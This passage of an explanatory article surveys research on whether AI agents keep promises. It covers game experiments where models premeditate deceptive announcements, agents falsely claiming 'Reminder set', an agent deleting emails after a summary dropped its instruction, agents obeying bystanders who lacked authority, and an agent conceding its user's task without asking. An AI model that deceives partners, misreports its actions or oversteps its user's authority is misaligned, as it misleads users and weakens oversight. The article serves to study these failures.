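| Dinner | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its promises, GPT-5.2 between 15.3% and 96.7%, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. Claude broke the fewest promises in four of the six games, but GPT-5.2 broke the fewest in the volunteer game.

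In most games, the agents that broke their word had written beforehand that they would. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, where it usually changed its plan after the announcements. An agent that hears others offer to volunteer has a good reason to withdraw its own offer, and doing so is not much like lying. The result can still be bad if several agents reason the same way, and the GPT-5.2 groups lost an average of 0.73 per agent per round.

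Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is also text the model generated, and may not reflect how the model made its choice. All the actions were simple enough for any agent to carry out, so these results do not cover promises that agents break because they forget them or cannot keep them.

### Honesty without cooperation

Agents that saw the consequences of their announcements often became more truthful. In the fishing game, Claude agents broke 95% of their commitments in the first round and 41% in the last. At first they took so much more than they had announced that every lake collapsed and no agent earned anything. By the tenth round they earned an average of 1.34 fish each, less than half of the three that the lake could support. Llama agents, which rarely broke their word in this game, earned about two fish each.

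In the dinner game, all the Claude agents broke their commitments in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds. The rate fell because the agents stopped promising to order the cheap dish. They still ordered the expensive one almost every time, so their payoffs hardly changed.

In the public goods game, agents can keep more of their commitments by contributing more or by promising less. GPT-5.2's rate of broken commitments fell from 97% to 5%, and Claude's from 100% to 8%. An agent's average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so average contributions can be calculated from the payoffs. By the last round, the GPT agents were contributing almost nothing and saying so, while the Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens, up from none.

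A high rate of kept promises is a poor measure of how well agents treat each other. An agent that announces every evening that it will take a shared resource for the whole night, and then does, has a perfect record. Trust ratings have the same flaw. In a dining game, Claude and GPT agents' trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5 as they learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Each agent's payoff stayed at 2, which is what each earns when everyone orders that dish.

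Agents did not always become more truthful with experience. The share of commitments that GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to 33% in the volunteer game and never fell below 90% in the dinner game.

### The puzzle of Llama's broken promises

Five Llama agents broke 98% of their commitments in the dinner game and still did better than the other models. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so each averaged 2.99, almost the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish. GPT agents broke their commitments about as often, but selfishly, announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and each earned 2. In the bar game, Llama agents said they would go out and then stayed at home. That harmed nobody, though two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each.

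It is not clear why Llama behaves this way. It may tend to choose the restrained action largely regardless of what it has announced. In the one-shot games, Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from the same family, ordered the cheap dish every time the researchers had announced the expensive one on its behalf.

The habit doesn't reduce earnings when all five agents are identical, but it does in mixed groups. A lone Llama agent dining with four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcements. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99, about 4 more than each of them.

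Shi and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. Their measurements give this mixed support. The lone Llama agent's order matched a Claude agent's announcement 55% of the time, but the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents finished well ahead, with 4.38 each, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama is too trusting. Among copies of itself, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though the others kept announcing the expensive one.

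The payoffs suggest a simpler account. They imply that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap option in roughly a third of rounds with GPT agents and half of rounds with Claude agents, while its companions almost never did. An agent that sometimes shows restraint will lose to companions that never do, whatever it thinks of their announcements. This account is incomplete too, because it does not explain why Llama ordered the cheap option so much more often with other Llama agents.

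The size of the gap also depends on the game. In the public goods game, where a contributor gets back part of what it gives, no pairing produced a gap above 0.45.

### Does asking for a plan invite deceit?

The planning prompt in these games asked the agent what it intended to do and, separately, what it would say in public. It stressed that the plan was private. The last prompt asked for the agent's "ACTUAL" action and reminded it of both the plan and the announcement. Every prompt told the agent to maximise its outcome. An agent could reasonably infer from these prompts that saying one thing and doing another was part of the game. The researchers ran no version without the private plan, so they could not tell how much of the premeditation came from asking for a plan.

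Shi, Zhang and colleagues took up this objection in a later paper, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement, where the agents gathered resources as stocks ran down. Each agent's goals were presented as a story, and the agents could write whatever they liked to each other. Their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The agents' goals agreed in some groups, competed in others, and were mixed in the rest.

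Agents with fully aligned goals still deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents and 19.31% for those with mixed goals. The gap between aligned and competing agents was much larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity instead of per message, because competing agents talked less and hoarded resources. Outright fabrication was two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones.

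The form of planned deception did change. Between 61% and 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to keep something to themselves. Premeditation also depended on the agents' goals. Competing agents had about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one, and the ratio was reversed for aligned agents.

So requiring an announcement probably does lead some agents to plan a lie when they would otherwise have planned to stay silent. The two sets of rates are not comparable, though, since a false report about resources is not a broken promise, and the settlement experiment used only one model. In *The Structure of Deception*, a thesis that brings the three studies together, Shi (2026) concludes that deception among agents is a family of different failures, each shaped by how the agents interact. For Maya, this means that Tom's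 agent may mislead her without ever promising anything. If it knew that some hours were free and chose not to mention them, a log of its messages would not show this.

### Promises in a workplace and in a war game

Agents with selfish instructions sometimes break fewer of their promises than this. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five agents play a 20-round public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own total earnings. In some versions the agents could talk, elect a manager or make private deals. Across all the experiments, Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises about contributions. This was roughly ten times the rate of any of the other five models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3.

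Several differences could explain why these rates are much lower than those in the ten-round games. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken only if the contribution missed the stated amount by more than five tokens or 25%, while Shi and colleagues counted any difference. Seyedin's prompt also asked for the public message and the contribution in a single reply, so agents could not reconsider after hearing the others, and it did not ask for a private plan to compare with the announcement. The models were also different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of asking for a private plan.

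The same agents were much less reliable about private deals. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models offered other agents favours in exchange for votes. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager 33%. Private messages also raised contributions less than public ones did. Agents contributed something 59% of the time without communication, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages.

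Compared with people, models do not look especially prone to breaking promises. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a war game modelled on Risk, in which four players fight over territories and each has a secret objective. Players can negotiate in private and agree, for instance, not to attack each other or to send each other troops. Deals are non-binding, and only one player can win. Forty people from a university played 82 games, each with one person against three agents, and the researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with agents only.

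People kept 65.4% of their agreements. A mixed pool of six models kept 70.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7%. People were significantly less reliable than Gemini, but the difference between people and the mixed pool could easily be chance. The abstract's claim that people were significantly less reliable than the agents is therefore true only for Gemini.

Gemini's private reasoning also revealed a deceptive message in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the pool, so an agent can mislead its partners more often and still keep more of its deals. People made simpler agreements and rarely promised troops, while Gemini promised them in about half of its deals. Some agreements were probably easy to keep because a player didn't want to attack that neighbour anyway. The percentages of deals kept therefore do not measure how agents behave when they would gain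 by breaking a deal.

### After a betrayal

An agent that keeps its promises also has to decide how to respond to a partner that doesn't. In the stag hunt, El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four players with a simple program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted the hare. The other three players, all language models, saw the full record of earlier rounds. Hunting the stag earns points only if all four players do it, so to maximize its points, a model should have switched to the hare once it was sure the program would never change.

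In the first round, 98% of the models' choices were to hunt the stag. In the second, after the lie was revealed, the figure fell to 43%, and it stayed between 27% and 43% through the fifth and final round. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always gave up on the stag for good, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually kept hunting it or returned to it, and earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for the models that gave up.

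In one final round, Qwen still gave weight to the liar's promises, although four rounds of evidence had discredited them. In its reasoning, Qwen noted that one player had consistently hunted the hare, but thought the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

The models that gave up protected themselves, but they could also end up breaking promises. In the second round of one game, Mixtral broadcast "commit" and then hunted the hare, explaining that another player had betrayed the group by saying "stag" and hunting the hare. One liar can make everyone's promises less reliable, including those of agents that started out honest.

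A program that lies only some of the time is harder to deal with. When the program hunted the hare in a random half of rounds, the models' cooperation fell more slowly, from 97% to 48%. The program earned 2.64 points a round, slightly more than the 2.37 earned by the models it deceived.

These reactions could vary with group size. GPT-4o permanently stopped cooperating in every group of four, sometimes before anyone had betrayed it, but did so in fewer than half of its games in groups of five and six. All these models are now old, and current ones may recognise sooner when a partner won't cooperate.

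### When to expect a kept promise

Whether agents keep unenforced promises depends partly on the game's incentives. In the weakest link game, a promise of full effort is self-committing, because an agent that expects full effort from the others does best to match it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in this game and always reached the best possible payoff of 5. But GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its commitments in the first round, and its groups averaged a payoff of 0.62. In the dinner game, where breaking a promise immediately raises an agent's payoff, both models began by breaking nearly all their promises.

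The improvement over ten rounds suggests that consequences agents can observe also matter. Punishment is less certain to help. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases on its own and in all cases when a manager could punish it. But the groups with managers could also talk, and talk without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95%. Qwen Plus contributed more often under a manager than on its own, but still broke between 13% and 33% of its promises.

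The researchers then varied who could see the punishments. Claude broke none of its promises when everyone could see the punishments, and 2% when even the punished agent did not know who had punished it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% to 2.4% and Grok's from 0% to 4.3%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 0% and Qwen's stayed above 21%. With five runs per version and no measure of how much they varied, changes this small are weak evidence that secrecy makes otherwise honest models break promises.

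An agent's partners can matter as much as its own habits. Without a manager, groups of Qwen agents contributed nothing, but a single Qwen agent among four Claude agents joined in, and the group kept contributing almost without exception for 20 rounds. When a mixed group without a manager included both Qwen and Grok, both drifted towards giving nothing. A promise that is safe to make to one set of agents can therefore be harmful to make to another, as Llama's losses at dinner also suggest. It would help an agent to know which model it is dealing with, or at least to begin with a small exchange and see what happens.

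The wording of the prompt may have the largest effect. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents in the war game to deceive when necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83%, and the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. They still kept 62.2% of their agreements, down from 70.6%. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, unenforced contracts worked well for agents with no instruction about whose payoff to pursue and badly for agents told to pursue their own. The losers of Anthropic's bake-off conceded although nothing forced them to. They had been told to complete a task and had no score to maximise.

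Just telling agents who can hear whom can undo an agreement. El Mir and colleagues arranged the four stag hunters in a ring, so that each saw messages only from its two neighbours. When the prompt did not mention this limit, all four hunted the stag in every round. When the prompt did mention it, all four hunted the stag in only 5% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues attribute the drop to agents worrying about players they cannot hear. But the prompt that disclosed the limit was also longer and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?", which strongly hints that it may not be. Even when every message was visible, the group succeeded in 70% of rounds with the longer prompt and 100% with the shorter one.

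Users can change this condition more easily than any of the others. Maya could tell her agent to get the best forecast it can and to keep any agreement it makes. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested whether the mismatches between models would persist if instructions stated explicitly what an announcement means. Maya's instruction would not protect her from a partner whose agent had no such instruction, and Tom's agent could exploit her agent's honesty if it knew about the instruction.

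## Why do agents fail to deliver on commitments they meant to keep?

Some agents in these experiments planned to break their promises before making them, but an agent can also fail to deliver without planning to. Suppose that at 22:00 Maya's agent promises Tom's agent to free a shared machine at 02:00. At 01:00, the software running Maya's agent replaces the agent's long working history with a short summary. At 01:30, a third agent, working for a colleague named Priya, says the promise no longer matters. At 02:00, Maya's jobs are still running on the machine.

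Maya's agent may have had no way to act at 02:00, so it could never have kept the promise. The summary may have left the promise out. Or Priya's agent may have talked Maya's agent out of keeping it. All three look like a broken promise to Tom, but they need different remedies.

### What a commitment consists of

Computer scientists defined commitments between software agents long before language models. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) described a commitment as a relation with four parts: the debtor that makes it, the creditor that receives it, the discharge condition that the debtor must bring about, and the group in which they deal with each other, which supplies the rules and settles disputes. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh stressed that most commitments also have a trigger, and that a violation occurs if the trigger happens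 and the debtor does not deliver.

Here Maya's agent is the debtor and Tom's agent is the creditor. The trigger is the clock reaching 02:00, the action is freeing the machine, and the group is everyone who uses the server, with its operator acting for them.

Singh credits Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology to the subject, with the argument that such relations consist of more than what the parties believe or intend. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, though it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. By the same reasoning, Maya's agent still owes Tom's agent the machine after forgetting its promise.

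The 1999 paper lists six things agents can do with a commitment: create it, discharge it, cancel it, release the debtor from it, pass the debt to a new debtor, or assign the claim to a new creditor. The debtor can cancel a commitment, within limits set by the group's policies. Only the creditor or the group can release the debtor. Priya's agent is neither, so it can't release the debtor.

### Promises that nothing could carry out

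*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that were already impossible to keep when the agent made them. A commitment is empty if the agent promises to act after the current turn but nothing in its tools or software can carry out the action. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. Many agents do not run at all between turns, so "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty unless something will start the agent again tomorrow.

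A promise can be empty in three ways:

- In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it promises an email but cannot send one.
- In a temporal failure, the agent will not be running at the promised time and cannot schedule anything.
- In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act but has no way to pass the request on.

Having the right tool helps an agent keep a promise only if the agent uses it. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn, such as one that sets a reminder, and unanchored if the agent could keep the promise but made no such call. They also count false claims, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set nothing.

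The benchmark has 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Models had either no tools, basic tools such as a clock, or the basic tools plus one of three additions: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass cases to human staff. The tests covered four small models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B, and produced 23,440 replies.

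GPT-6.1 Sol first looked for failures by picking out the promises in each reply, without seeing how the researchers had set up the agent. Fixed rules were then used to compare each promise with the agent's tools. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged whether the reply made a false claim, refused or asked a question, and a program combined the results into one label.

With no tools and no information about when they would run, the small models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty promises in 37.2% and false claims in 8.7%. The failure rate fell to 28.8% with a memory, 23.7% with a way to reach staff and 14.8% with a scheduler. Most of the remaining empty promises were ones the added tool could not help with. For example, models that could schedule a task still promised to send emails.

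The 45.9% failure rate is probably an overestimate. Human annotators disagreed with about three in ten of the checker's failure labels, and a cautious correction lowers the rate to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote more than half of the requests to fill gaps in the available data. Models failed in 26.2% of replies to real voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of replies to real customer-support requests.

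GPT-6.1 Sol, tested separately, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools and never made a false claim, though it judged its own replies. It usually said it could not do what the user had asked. When it had a scheduler, it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored, compared with 7.6% for the small models.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added a paragraph to the prompt stating when the agent runs and what it remembers. The second, a "capability card", told the model to call the right tool immediately or say it could not help. The third ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows the effect on the small models in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the agent could have fulfilled.

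| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting did best, but the same checker rejected the old replies and scored the new ones, which may have inflated the result. Rewriting also left the agent's tool calls unchanged, so it could turn an unanchored promise into an honest refusal but not into a scheduled action. A refusal would still help Tom's agent, which could look for another machine if it knew this one would stay busy.

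In all of these tests the creditor was a user. Nobody has yet measured how often agents make empty promises to each other.

### Promises that drop out of the summary

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise it and then continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction. An agent can lose a promise in compaction after handling it correctly for hours. This differs from the failure of the personal assistants that paid for a group order before reading a message, because they had never seen the request.

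Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked whether summaries preserved three rules during long programming tasks. Agents had to rebuild an existing program, and they could not copy it, wrap it or use the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked for lasting constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

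Agents could recover most of what a summary left out by rereading their files. But the rules existed only in the conversation, so once a summary dropped one, later summaries couldn't restore it. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A promise to stop at 02:00 probably belongs with the last two kinds, since Maya's agent can finish the forecast without remembering it.

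An agent that loses a rule will not necessarily break it. In the programming tasks, cheating began before the first summary, so compaction could not have started it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that compaction affects behaviour. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an older OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction in that message, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

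In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in the coding sessions. Those tests mostly used smaller models and placed one instruction at the start of a very long history, often stitched together from separate conversations. The coding sessions were real, and many of the instructions in them described the product. Neither study tested promises between agents, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often summaries keep them. Summaries were usually better at keeping instructions near the end of the history, so a 01:00 summary may be more likely to drop a promise made at 22:00 than one made at 00:55.

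Wang and colleagues had more success when they kept instructions out of the summary. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

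However, this list would not have included the promise to Tom, because the small model read only what users wrote, and Maya's agent made the promise in a message to another agent. A list for shared machines would have to cover messages between agents too.

### Who can cancel a promise?

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the rule that a promise belongs to its creditor. They give standing over a promise to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Standing does not depend on rank, so a manager who outranks the creditor has none by default, while a junior colleague may have it.

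Each test is a scripted workplace chat. In one example, Alice asks the shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees in a reply the researchers wrote in advance. After some unrelated messages, someone tells the assistant not to book the room. Later a bot announces that the agenda is final, and the assistant has to decide what to do. The researchers varied who cancelled and how, whether there was a policy on who may cancel, and how long the assistant had to wait. They reported results from 1,080 tests for each of six models.

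An assistant can make two errors: acting on a promise after the person it was made to has cancelled it, or dropping a promise because someone with no authority to cancel it said to. A test has to measure both, because an assistant can avoid the first by always dropping promises and the second by never dropping them. The table gives the results without a policy. The "go ahead" column covers cases in which Alice cancelled the promise and a bystander then told the assistant to continue.

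| Model | Acted after the creditor cancelled directly | Dropped without asking after a message from someone without standing | Dropped when nobody had cancelled | Obeyed a bystander's "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% | 72% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8% | 58% | 36% | 72% |
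| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

The smaller models tended to keep promises that no longer bound them. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge a cancellation, say it would not book the room, and then book it a few turns later. Llama dropped promises as often when nobody had cancelled as when someone had, so it was mostly forgetting them.

The larger models remembered the cancellation but did not check who had sent it. When a colleague with no authority to cancel a promise directly told them to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. When the instruction came from a manager, the figures were 97% and 100%. The 28% for gpt-6.1-sol is lower because it also covers hints and messages from bots, after which this model nearly always asked Alice.

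When a bystander told the models to go ahead despite Alice's cancellation, every model except gpt-6.1-sol usually obeyed. Many acted immediately, so they also ignored the original condition that the agenda be final.

Reasoning before answering made the small models behave more like the large ones. Gemma acted on 9% of cancelled promises instead of 53%, but it also dropped more promises when told to by someone without the authority to cancel them. Adding a paragraph of policy stating who may cancel a promise had nearly the opposite effect. It led the larger models to ask the creditor instead of obeying whoever spoke, but did little to stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises. For gpt-6-luna, that error rose from 21% to 49%.

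The chats were artificial, and one of the six tasks was flawed. It required an announcement but didn't supply the text, so gpt-6.1-sol asked for the text and never posted anything. This accounts for all of the model's apparent forgetting. The main findings hold without that task.

### What a ledger repairs

A commitment ledger is a record, outside the conversation, of what an agent has promised to whom and whether the promise still stands. Wei and colleagues first wrote one for the models. When the record named only the creditor, models wrongly dropped promises less often, but some acted on cancelled promises more often. Gemma's rate of acting on cancelled promises rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the record still showed an open promise to Alice after she had cancelled it. Recording the cancellation as well brought the rate down to 32%.

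Five of the models then kept their own ledgers. Each model could add a promise or change its status, and it saw the ledger again after every message. In each pair of figures in the next table, the first is without the ledger and the second is with it. The middle column subtracts the rate at which a model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. The last column shows how often models did the right thing, including telling the creditor where necessary, when they also had the policy.

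| Model | Acted on a released promise | Wrongly dropped, no policy | Correct, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 6% | 9%, 67% | 44%, 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 4% | 11%, 55% | 59%, 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 24% | −3%, 16% | 35%, 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 0% | 33%, 48% | 63%, 73% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21%, 0% | 22%, 31% | 49%, 83% |

With the ledger, every model except Llama almost entirely stopped acting on promises it had been released from. Llama recorded cancellations correctly but then often ignored them. When models had the ledger without the policy, they recorded a cancellation by someone who had no standing to cancel as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then followed the mistaken entry. Adding the policy almost eliminated this mistake for gpt-6-luna and Qwen3.8-27B, but Qwen3.5-9B still made it in 46% of runs and Llama in 68%. Using the ledger with the policy improved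 accuracy over the policy alone by clearly more than the margin of error only for gpt-6-luna.

A ledger also cannot give an agent the means to keep a promise. An entry that commits Maya's agent to act at 02:00 is useless if the agent will not run again until Maya wakes up. A ledger would not stop an agent that reads the entry and decides to break its promise, either.

### The machine at 02:00

The best time to protect the promise to Tom is 22:00, when Maya's agent makes it. The agent should first check that it has permission to stop Maya's jobs and that something will start it at 02:00. If either check fails, it should tell Tom's agent. If it can use a scheduler, it should immediately schedule a command that saves Maya's work and frees the machine. It should also write a ledger entry such as this one.

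| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | Maya's agent |
| Creditor | Tom's agent |
| Trigger | 02:00 |
| Action | Save Maya's work, stop the jobs, free the machine |
| May release | Tom's agent, anyone it names, the server's operator |
| Backed by | Scheduled command, with its number |
| Status | Open |

The scheduled command will now run even if Maya's agent forgets its promise after the 01:00 summary, but the agent still needs the ledger. Without it, the agent might start a two-hour job at 01:15 and lose most of the work when the command runs. If Tom's agent gave up its claim, Maya's agent would also need the command's number to cancel it, or Maya would lose the machine unnecessarily.

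*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes more statuses than "open". The promise is conditional until 02:00, then detached, meaning the action is due. It then becomes satisfied or violated. A release ends it without either result, so Tom's agent could not later complain of a breach.

At 01:30, Maya's agent should act according to what Priya's agent wrote. If it wrote "don't bother freeing the machine", Maya's agent's promise to free the machine stands, unless Tom's agent had named Priya's agent to decide. If it wrote that Tom's agent no longer needs the machine, Maya's agent should ask Tom's agent, because this evidence is second-hand. If it wrote that the machine will be down for repairs at 02:00, Maya's agent should check with the operator. If Tom's agent has already given up its claim and Priya's agent then writes "free it after all", Maya's agent can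 carry on with the forecast.

Maya's agent also needs a rule for when it asks and nobody replies. In the workplace test, gpt-6.1-sol sometimes checked a false claim, asked the colleague who had made it for confirmation, got no reply and never acted. If a promise has a deadline and nobody replies, the agent should treat the status as open, and the machine should go to Tom.

Maya's agent may behave worse than the assistant in the workplace test because it gains several hours of computing if it believes Priya's agent, whereas the assistant gained nothing by dropping Alice's booking. The operator could remove that temptation by holding the 02:00 command itself and accepting a cancellation only from Tom's agent or someone it has named. The promise would then be binding even if Maya's agent forgot it or Priya's agent persuaded it to back out.

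## Does an agreement between agents serve the people they act for?

Suppose Maya's agent keeps its promise and frees the machine at 02:00. Tom's tests finish on time. In the morning Maya finds half a forecast, and learns that her agent gave up the machine to another agent without asking her. The losers of Anthropic's bake-off went further and gave up their users' whole task. The case against such agreements runs as follows:

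1. A user gives an agent a goal, such as rewriting a server in Go.
2. The agent accepts a rule under which it may lose, such as a benchmark.
3. It loses and keeps its word.
4. It therefore abandons the user's instruction, and nobody has asked the user.

As *The Agents Called a Truce* puts it, "The truce succeeded, but the delegation failed."

All four steps are true of the two users who lost, but the agreement is only partly to blame. The server could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three users would be disappointed whatever their agents did. The agreement determined which two, before any of them could drop the request, explain why only Go would do, or ask the others what they were trying to achieve.

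### Was the agent entitled to concede?

Courts have long dealt with representatives who make deals that their employers dislike. A representative's actual authority covers what the principal (the person represented) has told it to do and whatever else it reasonably takes those instructions to include. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although the postal service would have charged $75. The employer never mentioned a price, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered the expense.

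*Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests looking for an AI agent's express authority in the user's commands and permission settings. Implied authority might come from the user's habit of letting the agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in.

By this test, Maya's agent can probably agree to a five-hour cap if five hours are enough for the forecast, since accepting the cap helps get the job done. The Go agent could reasonably enter a benchmark in the hope of getting the Go version accepted, but an order to write a Go server doesn't seem to include permission to hand the server over to Rust. The agent could certainly have stopped work and reported that it was stuck. That would have left its user free to say "carry on", whereas by conceding ownership of the codebase, the agent claimed to decide the matter for the user.

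Agency of necessity, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions, may be a narrow exception because it does not depend on the principal's consent. The classic case is a ship's master who sells a rotting cargo because he cannot reach its owner. A fight between agents that is wrecking a server is a similar emergency and might excuse a quick ceasefire. It would hardly excuse a permanent concession if the agent could have sent its user a message.

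An agent without actual authority can still bind its user through apparent authority, which exists when the user's own words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. Suppose Maya tells Tom, "Sort it out with my agent, it handles my server time," but privately tells the agent to concede no more than two hours. If the agent gives away the whole night, Tom can argue that he relied on what Maya said. The agent's own assurance that it had authority would not have been enough. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes the same distinction for customer-service chatbots, between the scripts a business gave the bot and what the business led customers to believe the bot could do.

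Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) treats this as a practical question about which permissions and credentials a company gave its agent, and how it presented them to others. Since 2000, a US federal statute has barred courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound. In the server experiment, nobody had presented any of the agents as able to negotiate, so real users in the losers' position could probably have disowned the deal.

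Apparent authority protects Tom, but Maya also needs it if she wants anyone to deal with her agent. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep their agents' profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, third parties could never rely on an agent. They still advise against applying agency law directly to software, because software cannot consent to the relationship and is not deterred by penalties. Instead, they use the law to identify problems that designers should prevent. They would use the software interfaces an agent has to go through to limit what it can do. They would also make the duty of loyalty, which requires a representative to put the principal's interests first, one of the aims of training.

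This kind of loyalty may be hard for current models. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) observes that developers mostly build agents to serve the one person in the conversation. In a negotiation, however, the agent may be talking to its user's rival. It then has to refuse concessions its user never authorised without becoming so defensive that it refuses the user's own requests. The Go agent may have conceded gracefully partly out of a habit of helping whoever is there, though Anthropic's experiment cannot show this.

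### Would the user have said yes beforehand?

An agent without permission might still argue that its user would have agreed if asked. In the earlier example, a contest that gave Rust a 50% chance of winning was worth 16.5 to the Go user, while a continued fight was worth only 10. That user should prefer the contest, even knowing that the agent will have to honour a loss for the contest to serve its purpose.

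But the users could also have talked to each other. Suppose they would have agreed to draw lots, which is worth 30 to each of them minus the cost of the delay. The Go user would prefer this to the contest unless waiting cost more than 13.5. The Rust user, whose agent proposed the contest, expects 39 from it and would prefer it even if waiting cost nothing, so is the user most likely to have approved it.

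The Go agent also had little information about what it was giving up. If nobody on its user's team can maintain a Rust program, a fast Rust server may be worth less to the team than the old Python one.

Some evidence suggests that people will accept fair rules in advance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly, and cooperated more in public goods games, when they acted through an agent programmed beforehand. The review attributes this to commitment, because a programmed agent cannot change course in anger. Many users might therefore authorise a rule they would want to break once they were losing. However, the people in those experiments knowingly delegated to agents with constrained behaviour, whereas the users in the server experiment had chosen only a language.

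### Good faith or loss of control?

Anthropic reads the bake-off partly as a warning. It wants agents that can work unsupervised but will stop and defer to a person when things are ambiguous, and it writes that the benefits of autonomy come "at the expense of corrigibility and oversight". Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent that treats its agreement with other agents as binding might refuse its user's order to resume work on the Go version. Anthropic does not describe anyone giving a losing agent that order, so it is unknown whether Mythos 5 would have refused.

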